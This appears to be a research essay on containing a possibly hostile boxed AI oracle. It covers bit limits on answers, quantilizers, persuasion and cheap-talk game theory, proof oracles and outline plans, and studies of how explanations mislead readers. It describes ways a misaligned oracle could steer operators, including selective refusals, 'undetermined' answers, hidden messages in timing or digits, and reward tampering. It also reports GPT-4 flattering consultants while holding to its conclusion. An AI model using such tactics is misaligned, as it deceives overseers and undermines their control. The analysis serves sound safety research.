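| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | no guarantee, because *Np* is above 1 |

The derivation does not depend on the oracle's intelligence or goals, so the limit would hold even if the oracle were far more capable than any person and its main goal were to cause a disaster. Few other safeguards have this property.

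*p* is hard to know because it has to cover everything the operators would do after reading the answer. People who drew a compound from a hat would test it very carefully, but they might rush ahead if they believed a brilliant adviser had recommended it. *p* must therefore be the risk from a random answer that the operators think came from the oracle.

A single bad item also makes the limit useless. If one of 32 plans is certain to end in disaster, a random choice has at least a 1 in 32 chance of disaster, so *p* is at least 1/32 and *Np* is at least 1. The formula then correctly allows the worst answer to be certain disaster. Claiming that *p* is one in a million for a list of 32 plans implies that no plan on it carries a risk above 32 in a million, and that requires evidence beyond the arithmetic.

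Operators can gather some evidence about the risk per choice from experience, but only slowly. If they have made *n* comparable choices without a disaster, they can be about 95% confident that the risk per choice is below 3/*n*. They would need around three million uneventful choices to support a figure of one in a million. After 3,000 choices, they could only say that the risk per choice was below 0.1%, which limits the risk from the worst of 32 answers to 3.2%.

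The result is more useful if the operators apply it to how they make the list. Suppose one in 100,000 of the proposals a company's staff ordinarily make would be disastrous. If the company draws 32 of them at random, the chance that the list contains a disastrous one is at most 0.032%. The adviser can only choose from the list, so the chance that it picks a disastrous proposal is also at most 0.032%, even if the company couldn't recognise one.

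Having the adviser choose from a short list of the staff's proposals would also give up less than one might expect. The best of 32 random proposals is, on average, better than about 97% of the proposals the staff might make, and the best of 1,024 is better than about 99.9%. An honest adviser can therefore do a great deal of good with five bits, which are enough to pick one proposal from 32. Another five bits would improve the pick's ranking much less, while multiplying the limit on risk by 32. But the best of the staff's proposals may still be well short of what the adviser could have invented, and the argument fails if the adviser's earlier answers have influenced what the staff now propose.

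### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built a similar argument into a rule for how an AI should choose. A *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution, such as the actions that a person might take, weighted by how likely each is. It ranks them by how well they serve its goal, then picks at random from the top fraction *q*. As Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out, no action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution *D*:

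*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*) / *q*

The expected cost therefore can't rise by more than the same factor. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, explains that the expected cost of a choice from the top 10% is at most ten times that of a choice from the base distribution, and that the limit for the top 1% is a hundred times. An oracle that picks the best of *N* equally likely answers is a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*N*, so the limit *Np* is a special case of this result.

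Suppose a company's staff have made a thousand proposals, one of which would be disastrous but looks best. A system that takes the best-looking proposal will choose it. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10% will choose it 1% of the time, and an oracle that picks the best-looking item from a random list of 32 will choose it 3.2% of the time.

The quantilizer provides this protection only if it ranks the actions by its stated goal and picks at random among the best. Operators who distrust an AI can't assume it does this, but they can impose a short list of answers on any system from outside. How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

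Both approaches need a good starting set. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers depend strongly on the base distribution and behave poorly in repeated games. If a quantilizer can make an action ten times more likely at each of six choices, it can make a particular sequence of six actions a million times more likely.

Carey adds that Taylor's guarantee holds only if there is a limit to how good a plan's hidden effects can be. Hidden effects are those that the stated goal leaves out. Suppose that nine of ten equally likely plans have a hidden benefit of 10 and the tenth has a hidden cost of 90. The average hidden cost is zero because the benefits offset the harm, and ten times zero is still zero, yet a quantilizer could pick the tenth plan. Operators who estimate *p* for a list avoid this mistake if they count disasters without offsetting them against successes.

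Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple simulated tasks where the measured goal was a poor guide to the real one. In one, the reward depended on how far a hopping robot leaned forward, and an agent trained to maximise it made the robot lean over and fall. Quantilizers that copied the higher-scoring human demonstrations did better than full maximisers in all three tasks. Compared with a system that simply copied people, only the strictest quantilizer in the hopping task did clearly better, and quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. When operators have a list of good options but no reliable way to score them, the adviser's choice may therefore not be much better than a random pick.

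### What the design takes for granted

Everything so far assumes that the box is sealed and only the chosen item gets out. If the oracle can also choose which second of a minute to reply in, a list of 32 answers allows 32 × 60 = 1,920 possible messages. The outside software should therefore release every answer at a fixed time and in a fixed format.

The operators must also ensure that every answer on the list is safe. Chemists can remove compounds that resemble known poisons, but not those with harmful effects that only the oracle can foresee. The oracle is worth consulting because it can foresee effects that chemists can't.

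The reward has to be based on outcomes that the operators care about and can measure before the episode ends. If a drug damages the heart after five years but the trial lasts only one, the oracle loses no reward by recommending it. The company could wait six years before giving the reward, but the oracle would then have six years in which it might increase its reward by influencing events. In one contest entry, the question was which private company's prisons would lead to the least reoffending, and the episode lasted eight years.

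The reward must also be safe from tampering by others. A commenter on the contest imagined a case in which a hostile AI is about to arise and one of the actions on the oracle's list would stop it. The oracle might advise against that action if it expected the hostile AI to take control and give it the maximum reward. The oracle could do this by choosing from a short list that people had written, without having to persuade anyone.

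The weakest assumption is that the system doesn't care about later questions. As with the counterfactual oracle, training may not produce the motive the reward was meant to instil. Another commenter objected to arguments of the form "manipulation doesn't help to earn the reward, so the model won't manipulate", and wanted a reason to think that training would find a model that doesn't manipulate. One entrant pointed out that ordinary training can't distinguish a model that cares about one episode from a model that cares about all of them if both behave the same way during training.

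The low-bandwidth oracle's reward depends on what happens after people act on its answer. Bengio and colleagues exclude this kind of reward when training their Predictor. They contrast their approach with earlier work that tried to contain a finished superintelligence. They would contain the training process itself, so that preferences are unlikely to form at all.

A company could combine the Predictor with a short list. It would ask the Predictor for the probability that each of the forty compounds will succeed, and ordinary code would show the operators only the name of the compound with the highest probability. They would still get a five-bit answer, but no one would have trained the system on the results of following its advice.

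## How much influence a one-bit answer can have

The number of permitted answers limits how much worse a hostile choice among them can be than a random one. This limit helps little when a random choice would itself be unacceptable, as it would be for a government deciding whether to go to war.

An adviser's influence depends on how much the operators' next steps would differ from one answer to another. Even a long essay has no effect if they would do the same thing whatever the adviser said, and a one-bit answer can determine whether there is a war if they would start one after a "yes" but not after a "no".

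### Small answers to large questions

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that an oracle limited to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" could still steer human development by choosing which questions to answer with "undetermined". Suppose a government asks which of ten lines of energy research can succeed, and nine of them can. The oracle says "yes" to three and "undetermined" to the other six, so the government funds those three. If the oracle can determine that the other six would also succeed, its "undetermined" answers are false, but nobody can show this because nobody else knows what the oracle can work out.

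A later forum post argued that an oracle restricted to "yes" and "no" could still convey a complete plan. Any procedure can be written in ones and zeros, so the oracle could dictate it one digit at a time. Readers objected that the operators would have to ask about each digit in turn and could easily refuse. At one question a minute, a program of 10,000 characters would take about eight weeks. Still, the restriction can't stop a reckless operator who wants the program.

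A one-bit answer can have a lot of influence without any dictation if the question is important enough. In *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an unfinished dialogue by Yudkowsky and others, one speaker suggests asking an oracle which of two policies, both supplied by its operators, would better get the world through the dangers of AI. The other replies that an oracle with the wrong goals could use its answer to steer the future towards a hostile AI.

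### The prosecutor's report

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether a persuader can gain by steering a perfectly rational reader who knows exactly what the persuader is doing. Their main example is a trial. The judge and the prosecutor agree that the defendant is 30% likely to be guilty. The judge wants only to reach the correct verdict, and so convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty.

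The prosecutor decides in advance which tests to run and which witnesses to question, and the law requires a full and honest report of the result. In effect, the prosecutor chooses how often guilty and innocent defendants will receive the report "guilty". With no report, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. With a perfectly informative investigation, the judge convicts the 30% who are guilty and is always right. The prosecutor's best rule lies between the two:

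Pr("guilty" | guilty) = 1

Pr("guilty" | innocent) = 3/7

Out of 100 defendants, the results are as follows.

| Report and verdict | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Guilty", convicted | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| "Innocent", acquitted | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Half of the defendants reported as guilty are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that 70% are innocent. The verdicts are right for 30 guilty and 40 innocent people in every 100, the same accuracy as with no report. Knowing the rule doesn't help the judge, because each conviction is a reasonable response to the report.

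The prosecutor can't get more than 60% of defendants convicted. The judge's estimated probabilities of guilt after the report must average to the original 0.3. If the judge convicts a share *s* of defendants, and each is at least 50% likely to be guilty, then 0.5*s* can't exceed 0.3, so *s* can't exceed 0.6.

An honest report and the prosecutor's report are both one bit long, but some of that bit may be noise. The honest report reduces the judge's uncertainty about guilt by 0.88 bits, and the prosecutor's reduces it by 0.28 bits. The prosecutor gets twice as many convictions as honest reporting would, with about a third of the information.

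Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the prosecutor could replace any reporting rule with one that only recommends a verdict and do equally well, and that no other form of communication would give the prosecutor a larger gain. A thousand-page brief would therefore influence a perfectly rational judge no more than a one-bit recommendation. This is a problem for the low-bandwidth proposal, because a hostile adviser to a perfectly rational drug company would need only to name a compound. Limits on length protect readers who are not perfectly rational, such as those in the persuasion experiments, whom longer messages persuaded more.

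On average, the judge is no worse off for reading the report, because the judge could have ignored it, but thirty innocent people go to prison. A judge who thought this worse than freeing thirty guilty people should have required stronger evidence.

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) extends the trial to many yes-or-no facts. The reader tries to guess as many as possible correctly, and the AI tries to get the reader to guess "yes" as often as possible. If the facts are independent, the AI's best strategy leaves the reader no better off than with no advice. Suppose each of forty unrelated compounds has a 30% chance of working. A company that guesses none will work expects to get 28 guesses right, and it would still expect 28 after consulting an adviser that tries to get all forty tested. If the facts are related, the reader may gain something, but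 never more than half the gap between their unaided score and a perfect one.

### Advisers that can't bind themselves

The prosecutor gains only because the judge knows the report follows the announced rule. Without that guarantee, the prosecutor would report everyone as guilty, and a judge who expected this would ignore the report. Economists call a message *cheap talk* when the sender loses nothing by sending it and the reader can't verify it.

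*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when people's interests partly agree, a sender using cheap talk in effect reports only which of several ranges contains the truth. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof, but the theorem stands.

Suppose a company asks its adviser what share of the research budget a project deserves. Any share from 0 to 100% is equally likely to be right, and the adviser wants the company to spend 10 percentage points too much. If the company believed exact figures, the adviser would say 50% when the right share was 40%. If the company learned to subtract 10, the adviser would add 20, so no rule for reporting exact figures is stable.

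A coarse rule can be stable because the only lie available to the adviser would take the company too far. Suppose the adviser says "small" if the right share is below 30% and "large" if it is above. The company then spends the midpoint of the reported range, either 15% or 65%. If the right share is 25%, the adviser would like the company to spend 35%. That is closer to 15% than to 65%, so the adviser truthfully says "small". If the right share is exactly 30%, the adviser would like 40%, which is halfway between the two, so it has no preference between the answers.

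In general, if the adviser wants the result to be higher by *b* on a scale from 0 to 1, each range must be wider than the one below it by 4*b*. This limits how many ranges fit on the scale. The largest possible number is

*N*(*b*) = ⌈−½ + ½√(1 + 2/*b*)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

| Adviser's bias, *b* | Most ranges it can credibly report | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | about 2.8 |
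| 0.04 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.08 | 3 | about 1.6 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 |

This gives the low-bandwidth proposal some unexpected support. A wary company could believe at most one bit from an adviser with a bias of 0.12, so it would lose nothing by limiting the adviser to one. With a bias of 0.25 or more, it would have no reason to consult the adviser. But the calculation assumes that the company knows the bias and asks only once.

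*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) argues that cheap talk describes AI advisers better than the trial does, because an AI answers after it has seen the facts and can't commit itself to a rule that outsiders can verify. A trained model arguably does follow a fixed rule, which its developers can study by asking it thousands of test questions, but a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently in real use. For a boxed adviser with unknown aims, cheap talk seems the better description of a single answer, and the trial shows the most that such an adviser could achieve against a rational reader.

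### When readers misjudge the adviser's aims

Today's language models reveal more in this game than the theory predicts. Hasani Balyani and colleagues told eight models the true value, their bias and how they would be scored, and had each send messages to a reader. Across 39,569 messages, the models usually stated the true value plus their bias. On a scale where 1 means full disclosure, the messages scored about 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, while the most informative stable rule would score 0.18. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

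A reader who knows the adviser's bias can subtract it and recover the truth, so the exaggeration has no effect. But if the reader thinks the adviser is unbiased, they will make the choice its bias favors, and if they subtract only 0.04 when the bias is 0.12, their estimate will still be 0.08 too high.

The models' openness may not last. When the researchers told them how many ranges a stable rule would have, the reasoning models named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other models almost never did. The reasoning models were evidently capable of strategic vagueness but did not use it unprompted.

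Misjudging an adviser's aims costs more when its answer decides everything. Suppose the judge thinks the prosecutor is honest with probability *h*, and otherwise says "guilty" about everyone. After hearing "guilty", the judge should estimate the probability of guilt as

0.3 / (0.3*h* + (1 − *h*))

This reaches 0.5 when *h* is 4/7, or about 57%. A dishonest prosecutor whom the judge trusts that much can get every defendant convicted by giving the same report for all of them. The report then contains no information, and the judge is right only 30% of the time.

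### Honest answers that do harm

Even an adviser whose goal is to help can do harm with a short answer if others can read it. Mattsson and colleagues' treasure hunt shows that the value of a true answer depends on who else has it. They also prove a more general result about games between a defender and an attacker in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Both sides can read the AI's advice, and the attacker can calculate at least as well as the defender. In almost all such games, it is fairly easy to work out the attacker's best strategy from the defender's, so advice that always lets the defender find their best strategy also always lets the attacker find theirs. The theorem covers only advice that is as helpful as possible, and does not show how much harm slightly less helpful advice would do.

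The AI can sometimes solve the problem by saying less. In another example, four situations are equally likely. In two of them, only the defender's move matters, and in the other two, only the attacker's does. If the AI always names the situation, each side expects half the winnings, the same as with no advice. If it names the situation only when the defender's move matters, and otherwise gives a fixed blank reply, the defender expects three-quarters.

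But a blank reply can also reveal information. Suppose a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. The attacker makes a minor attack, which leaves the defender with a payoff of 2. Now add an AI that knows the defender's strength, acts in the defender's interest, and can publicly prove what it reveals. If the defender is strong, the AI reveals this and the attacker stays away, for a payoff of 3. The attacker therefore takes silence as a sign of weakness and makes a major attack, for a payoff of −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. The AI could prevent this by binding itself to permanent silence, but without that commitment it will always have a reason to reveal that a defender is strong. If an oracle is known to be well informed, its "undetermined" could reveal information in the same way.

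A true answer can also do harm by discouraging further investigation. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, studied people who hear from an AI, decide how much more information to pay for, and then act. In their main example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient, and not treating has a value of 0.

| Patient's condition | Probability | Value of treating |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, mild benefit | 0.3 | 1 |
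| Treatment would be harmful | 0.6 | −3 |
| Severe | 0.1 | 3 |

Without the AI, the doctor pays for tests, and the average value of the decisions is 0.364. The AI then offers one bit, always correct, about whether the condition is severe. If it is, the doctor treats the patient. If it isn't, the odds are two to one that treatment would be harmful, and more tests no longer seem worth their cost, so the doctor doesn't treat. The average value falls to 0.300, a drop of 17.6%, because some low-risk patients miss a treatment that would have helped them.

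The doctor has behaved rationally. After subtracting the cost of the tests, the doctor's own result improves from 0.120 to 0.300, but the patients bear the loss.

If the AI identified all three conditions, the value would rise to 0.600, so more informative advice can make decisions worse before it makes them better. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever a signal harms decisions in this way, some series of increasingly informative signals first makes decisions worse and then improves them.

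The example shows that the harm is possible, but it may be rare or small. The paper also proves that, for a broad class of testing costs, the harm can't occur when there are only two possible states of the world. That proof doesn't cover a compound that can work or fail and be safe or toxic, because those possibilities make four states. In a second example, with four categories of patient, the loss was only about 0.6%, but a hostile adviser could look for the true answer most likely to stop the company's tests.

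### What operators can settle beforehand

Before they ask a question, operators can write down what they would do after each permitted answer. If they couldn't tolerate the result of acting on a false answer, they can change the question. For example, a company could ask which of two compounds should have the next small trial, instead of whether to put all its money into one compound. It could also decide that an answer of "undetermined" will send a project through the ordinary review instead of ending it. These precautions limit the size of losses that the operators can foresee, but they don't help with dangers that only the adviser can see.

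Independent evidence reduces how far the adviser can move a decision. In the trial example, the prosecutor could raise convictions from zero to 60%. Suppose the judge also orders a forensic test that is right 90% of the time, for guilty and innocent defendants alike. With the test alone, the judge convicts 34% of defendants and is right 90% of the time. A prosecutor who knows that the test is coming can raise convictions only to 38.5%, and the judge is still right 90% of the time. This protection depends on the judge carrying out the test whatever the prosecutor reports, which the doctor in the other example did not do.

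A second AI's opinion is weaker evidence if the adviser can predict it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models a person who combines an adviser's recommendation with one from a personal AI. Suppose the person averages the two figures. If the personal AI will say 40 and the adviser wants the result to be 60, the adviser says 80. The adviser can hit its target only if it knows for certain whether the person will consult the other AI, so operators could seek second opinions at random. Limiting the adviser to a short list of answers also helps, because an adviser that can say only "yes" or "no" can't exaggerate.

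Consulting several advisers with different aims may do more. Yachbes and Tardos describe a 2025 result by Collina and colleagues, in which a person who consults competing misaligned AIs can do about as well as one who consults a perfectly aligned AI. This requires some weighted mixture of the AIs' aims to come close to the person's own. Five copies of the same model would not meet this condition if they all had the same wrong aim.

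Operators can also commit to a standard before they hear the answer. If the judge publicly promises to convict only when guilt is at least 90% likely, the prosecutor has to run a better investigation to get any convictions. The prosecutor's best rule is then to report "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and only about three of the 70 innocent ones.

| How the judge uses the report | Convictions | Judge is right |
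|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0% | 70% |
| Convicts at 50% or above | 60% | 70% |
| Commits to 90% | 33% | 96.7% |
| Believes every "guilty" | up to 100% | as low as 30% |

The higher standard works only if the prosecutor believes the judge will keep to it. It also makes the judge less accurate when no available investigation can meet it. If the best investigation reported "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants out of 100 and for an average of 7.5 innocent ones, a "guilty" report would make guilt only 80% likely. A judge who followed the reports would be right 92.5% of the time, while the committed judge would acquit everyone and be right 70% of the time.

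The operators of a boxed adviser can't apply a 90% standard directly, because they don't know what rule its answers follow. If the adviser is either honest or says "yes" to everything, and the odds are the same as in the trial, they would need to be about 95% sure of its honesty. They can more easily commit to actions. A company might decide to fund a pilot study if the answer is "yes", and to base any further funding only on the pilot's results. It might also commit to completing its planned tests whatever the adviser says. The doctor who did this would make decisions at least as good as those made without the AI, but would have to run some tests that no longer looked worthwhile.

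People tend to abandon such commitments when someone gives them a good reason to make an exception. An adviser that can only say "yes" can't give a reason, but one that writes essays could argue, for instance, that a rival is about to patent the compound and the pilot would take too long.

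## Which kinds of answer to allow: verdicts, proofs, outline plans and explanations

An adviser limited to one-word answers has little room to steer its operators, but they have nothing to check. Allowing an essay would give them plenty to check, but it would also give the adviser many more ways to mislead them. Operators can compare these and the forms of answer in between by how much choice each leaves the adviser and how well people can verify the answer.

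Suppose a drug company has eight possible treatments for a lung disease and can afford to develop one. It could ask its adviser for any of the answers below. The figures for prose use the earlier estimate of about five bits per word.

| Form of answer | What the company receives | Adviser's choice, in bits | What people can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The name of one treatment | 3 | Nothing until the trials |
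| Probabilities | Each treatment's chance of success, to the nearest per cent | about 53 | The adviser's record, after many trials |
| Machine-checked proof | "Proved" or "not proved" | 1 | Everything in the theorem and nothing outside it |
| Outline plan | 40 words on what to develop, for whom and how | about 200 | Whether the plan makes sense and staff can carry it out |
| Complete design | 50 pages on the formula, dose, manufacture and trials | about 100,000 | Each detail, given enough time and knowledge |
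| Explanation in dialogue | Six replies of 300 words | about 9,000 | The facts mentioned, but not the ones left out |

The dialogue contains fewer bits than the complete design, but the adviser writes each reply after reading the company's latest objection.

### Verdicts and probabilities

If the adviser only names treatment 4, nobody learns whether it was far ahead of the others or what might make it fail. Probabilities are more informative. A forecast of 35% for treatment 4 and 34% for treatment 7 would suggest the choice between them hardly matters, and the company could score the forecasts later.

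But probabilities also let the adviser send more information. Eight figures to the nearest per cent can carry 53 bits, about half of them in final digits that would rarely affect a decision. Another AI system with access to the company's files could read a message hidden in those digits. Rounding each figure to the nearest ten per cent would cut the total to 28 bits and lose little useful information.

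The company would also need a long record before the scores were informative. It would need results from about forty treatments to tell a group that succeeds half the time from one that succeeds 30% of the time. Even an excellent record would not show that the adviser was honest about the one treatment it had a reason to promote.

### Proofs that a machine can check

People can rely on a machine-checked proof without trusting its author or understanding its argument. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, therefore suggested that safety researchers work on oracles for mathematics. They regarded computer algebra systems, which solve equations and calculate integrals, as primitive examples, but these programs don't prove their answers. Theorem provers check every step from stated axioms but are laborious to use. Sarma and Hay wanted researchers to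 combine the two. They warned that a more general AI could exploit flaws in a mathematical oracle to give people hard-to-verify answers as part of a plan nobody had noticed.

Yudkowsky's *provability oracle* lets out as little information as possible. People write down a theorem, the AI sends a proof to a checking program, and only the checker's verdict reaches them. Nobody reads the proof, because the AI could have hidden a message in it. Yudkowsky accepted that this might work but doubted that it would much reduce the danger from AI, because in his own field the hard part is working out what to prove. If the AI could also suggest theorems, it would regain much of its freedom to steer people.

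The post *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* describes how operators could get much more than a "yes" from such a system. Suppose engineers have a precise test that any acceptable chip design must pass.

1. They ask whether any design shorter than a given length passes, and adjust the length until they know how long the shortest one is.
2. They ask whether a passing design of that length begins with 0. If not, it must begin with 1.
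3. They ask about the next digit in the same way, given the digits they already have, and continue to the end.

This gives the engineers the shortest passing design, or the first in numerical order if several are equally short. The test and the questions determine the design, so the adviser can't substitute another that also passes. The adviser can only choose whether to answer. Suppose the design has 1,000 digits and the engineers give up at the first refusal. When they ask for the digits, the adviser can refuse at any one of them or answer them all. That makes 1,001 possible outcomes, so the adviser has only about 10 bits of choice even though the answer is long.

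The AI can prove a "yes" by showing the checker a suitable design, but to prove a "no" it must show that none exists. An *interactive proof* can do this through a series of random questions that a liar would be very unlikely to keep answering correctly. Suppose the AI claims that two large network diagrams are different, meaning that no relabelling would turn one into the other. The checker secretly picks one at random, shuffles its labels and asks the AI which diagram it came from. A capable AI can always tell if the diagrams are different, but can only guess if they are the same. Its chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

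Refusals remain a serious weakness. An AI might steer its operators towards other questions, and eventually towards a plan it prefers, by withholding answers it could prove. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* calls this a potentially fatal obstacle. Operators could decide in advance what to ask after each possible response, but they would then have to know most of the plan themselves.

Proofs would help little with the lung disease, because nobody can state "treatment 4 will help patients" as a theorem. The company could ask for a proof that a dosing schedule keeps the drug below a toxic level in a mathematical model of the body. But if the model leaves out how slowly a damaged liver removes the drug, the schedule could still be toxic for patients with liver damage, even if the proof is flawless.

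### Outline plans

A high-level answer gives a goal, direction or outline and leaves the details to people. For the lung disease, the adviser might write: "Develop treatment 4 as an inhaled powder. Start with patients in the early stages. Judge it by how far they can walk after six months." The company's chemists would choose the dose and the ingredients of the powder, and its doctors would design the trial.

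The main argument for outline plans is that they leave less room for hidden flaws. An adviser that writes the whole design can choose, from several hundred details, one where reviewers are likely to miss a flaw. An adviser that writes only the outline doesn't choose the solvent or the manufacturing process. To cause harm through those details, it would have to predict what the staff will choose and find an outline for which their ordinary choices would cause harm. The staff also know why they made each choice, so they can adapt better when something unexpected happens.

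The company can strengthen this protection by turning the outline into a form with fixed options.

| Field | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 8 | 3 |
| Group of patients | 4 | 2 |
| Way of giving the drug | 4 | 2 |
| Measure of success | 8 | 3 |
| Whole outline | 1,024 | 10 |

The limit *Np* on the risk from the worst answer then applies to the finished plan, where *p* is now the chance of disaster if the staff completed a random outline from the form. This holds however complicated the plan becomes, as long as the adviser has no influence on the details. An outline of 40 words that the adviser writes freely gives no such assurance, because nobody can review all the outlines it could write.

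High-level answers can also be very useful. Suppose a company has 1,000 plausible research directions, each takes a year to explore, and only one works. Trying them in random order would take about 500 years on average, and ten bits of honest advice would save nearly all of that time. An outline is much less useful when the hard part is a detail, such as a manufacturing step that no chemist knows.

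The main argument against high-level answers is that the choice of direction may matter more than everything else. If treatment 4 has a 40% chance of working and treatment 7 has a 10% chance, good work on the details might add only a few percentage points to either. An adviser trying to make the company fail can recommend treatment 7, and competent people may then spend years on it. An outline plan therefore protects the company much better against sabotage in the details than against bad advice about which treatment to pursue.

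Some directions are dangerous even when people carry them out well. "Deliver the gene with a virus that spreads from patient to patient" is a short outline, and a biologist could understand every step, but the idea itself is dangerous. On a form with fixed options, the company could remove that option beforehand, provided someone recognised the risk. Yudkowsky worried about this when he considered asking a boxed AI to outline a new kind of AI, since even an outline with a proof attached might contain a trick that nobody recognised.

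An outline may also leave out what people need to judge it. The adviser might expect treatment 4 to work only in patients who lack a common genetic variant, but the form has no field for this. Even an honest adviser would then give advice that fails for many patients. If the trial disappointed, the company couldn't easily tell whether the direction was wrong or its own staff had got a detail wrong. A hostile adviser would benefit from that uncertainty, because people would have less reason to stop trusting it.

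A partial remedy is to have the adviser also predict an early result, such as a particular reduction in lung scarring in mice within three months. The company could write the list of possible results itself, so that the prediction adds only a few bits, and stop if the predicted result doesn't appear. This would expose some bad directions at little expense, but not a treatment that works well in mice and harms people.

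### Complete designs

A complete design saves the most work and can include things the company's staff would never have invented. In principle, they can inspect all of it, but reviewers who catch 99 out of 100 kinds of flaw are still vulnerable to an adviser that can predict which kind they will miss. Their success at finding ordinary mistakes is only weak evidence that they would find a deliberate one.

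Understanding the parts may not be enough either. In a 2022 essay published by MIRI, Yudkowsky imagined showing the whole design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They still wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because that depends on physical laws they don't know. Given only an outline, such as "Compress this vapour until it turns liquid, let it cool outdoors, then let it evaporate indoors", they could follow each step but still not know what result to expect.

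They could, however, build a small one and feel the air. A design is much easier to test than to understand when its effects appear quickly and on a small scale. The company can test a sample of a drug for purity within days, but finding out whether the drug causes cancer after ten years takes much longer. A complete design gives the adviser far more ways to introduce a delayed harm like this than an outline would.

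### What explanations do to readers

Asking for reasons is the natural way to make a short answer checkable. But reasons make the message longer, and longer messages are more persuasive, so reasons help only if they make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which they haven't done in most experiments so far.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which people read a language model's answer to a question, along with its explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. Given one right answer and one wrong one, the model's internal probabilities favoured the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. The estimates of people who read its ordinary explanations favoured the right one only about 59% to 60% of the time.

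In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. For one model, the long explanations had about 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and the model's stated confidence, in about nine words. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People succeeded 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the nine-word version, which is not a meaningful difference.

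When the researchers selected the cases in which the nine-word version's "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" matched the model's internal probability, people were better at judging whether its answers were right. Choosing among three levels of confidence takes only 1.6 bits. But people's own answers did not improve, and a hostile adviser could say "sure" whenever it wanted to be believed.

Other experiments compare a bare recommendation with one that gives reasons. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where an AI disagreed with a person's first choice. People with no experience of AI who were given written explanations switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong.

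Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with the help of an AI that was right three-quarters of the time. When the AI gave written reasons, people followed 74.6% of its correct advice, up from 69.9% without them. They rejected 37.7% of its wrong advice, compared with 40.0% without reasons, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Overall accuracy improved because people agreed more often with an AI that was usually right.

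Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and its specifications. When the two assessments agreed, showing them reduced the share of wrong advice that participants rejected from 37.5% to 25.0%, even though the researchers had made sure that agreement didn't indicate accuracy. Both assessments came from the same model. Similarly, if an adviser gives the company three lines of reasoning for treatment 4, they may amount to only one opinion.

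When advice came with neither reasons nor separate assessments, people followed 67.8% of correct advice and rejected 43.8% of wrong advice. With both, they followed 77.4% of correct advice and rejected 35.4% of wrong advice. If people responded the same way to a less reliable adviser, adding both would improve their decisions only if the adviser was right more than about 47% of the time, and would make them worse if it was right less often than that.

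Dialogue adds a further difficulty, because the adviser can respond to doubts. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes the study *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, in which 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictional company's clothing brands to invest in. When they questioned its recommendation, the model first gave more figures to support it. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be more open, but kept to its conclusion. It then used a wider range of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to their working relationship.

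Nobody had given this model a hidden goal. Walsh reports how it responded but not how often the consultants gave in. Still, asking an adviser to defend its answer is a poor way to test that answer. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the conversation, which for the lung disease would mean consulting the laboratory records.

### When checking adds to the error

Looking things up independently is better in principle, but people tend to look for support for the answer they were given. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers questions about surgery, two areas of law and Lojban, an invented language. The participants saw GPT-4's answer, knew that such answers were usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Afterwards they were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Their confidence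 rose less for wrong answers, so the research helped them a little to tell right answers from wrong ones.

By the end, participants were right 74% of the time and GPT-4 had been right 75% of the time, so they would have done as well by accepting its answers. Another group, which also received research questions from GPT-4 to help them check its work, was right 73% of the time. Where GPT-4 had been wrong, experts thought only 39% of these questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Some participants said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as confirmation.

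Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier study in which people who talked with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, each additional turn of conversation was associated with about 7% lower odds of a correct answer. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so the extra turns may not have caused the errors. But the pattern suggests that people answered what they knew and accepted the model's answers for the rest. That strategy works well with an honest model but gives no protection against a hostile one.

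These participants were not experts, and a lung specialist given a week should do better. Reviewers who don't know which treatment the adviser chose would also have no answer to confirm.

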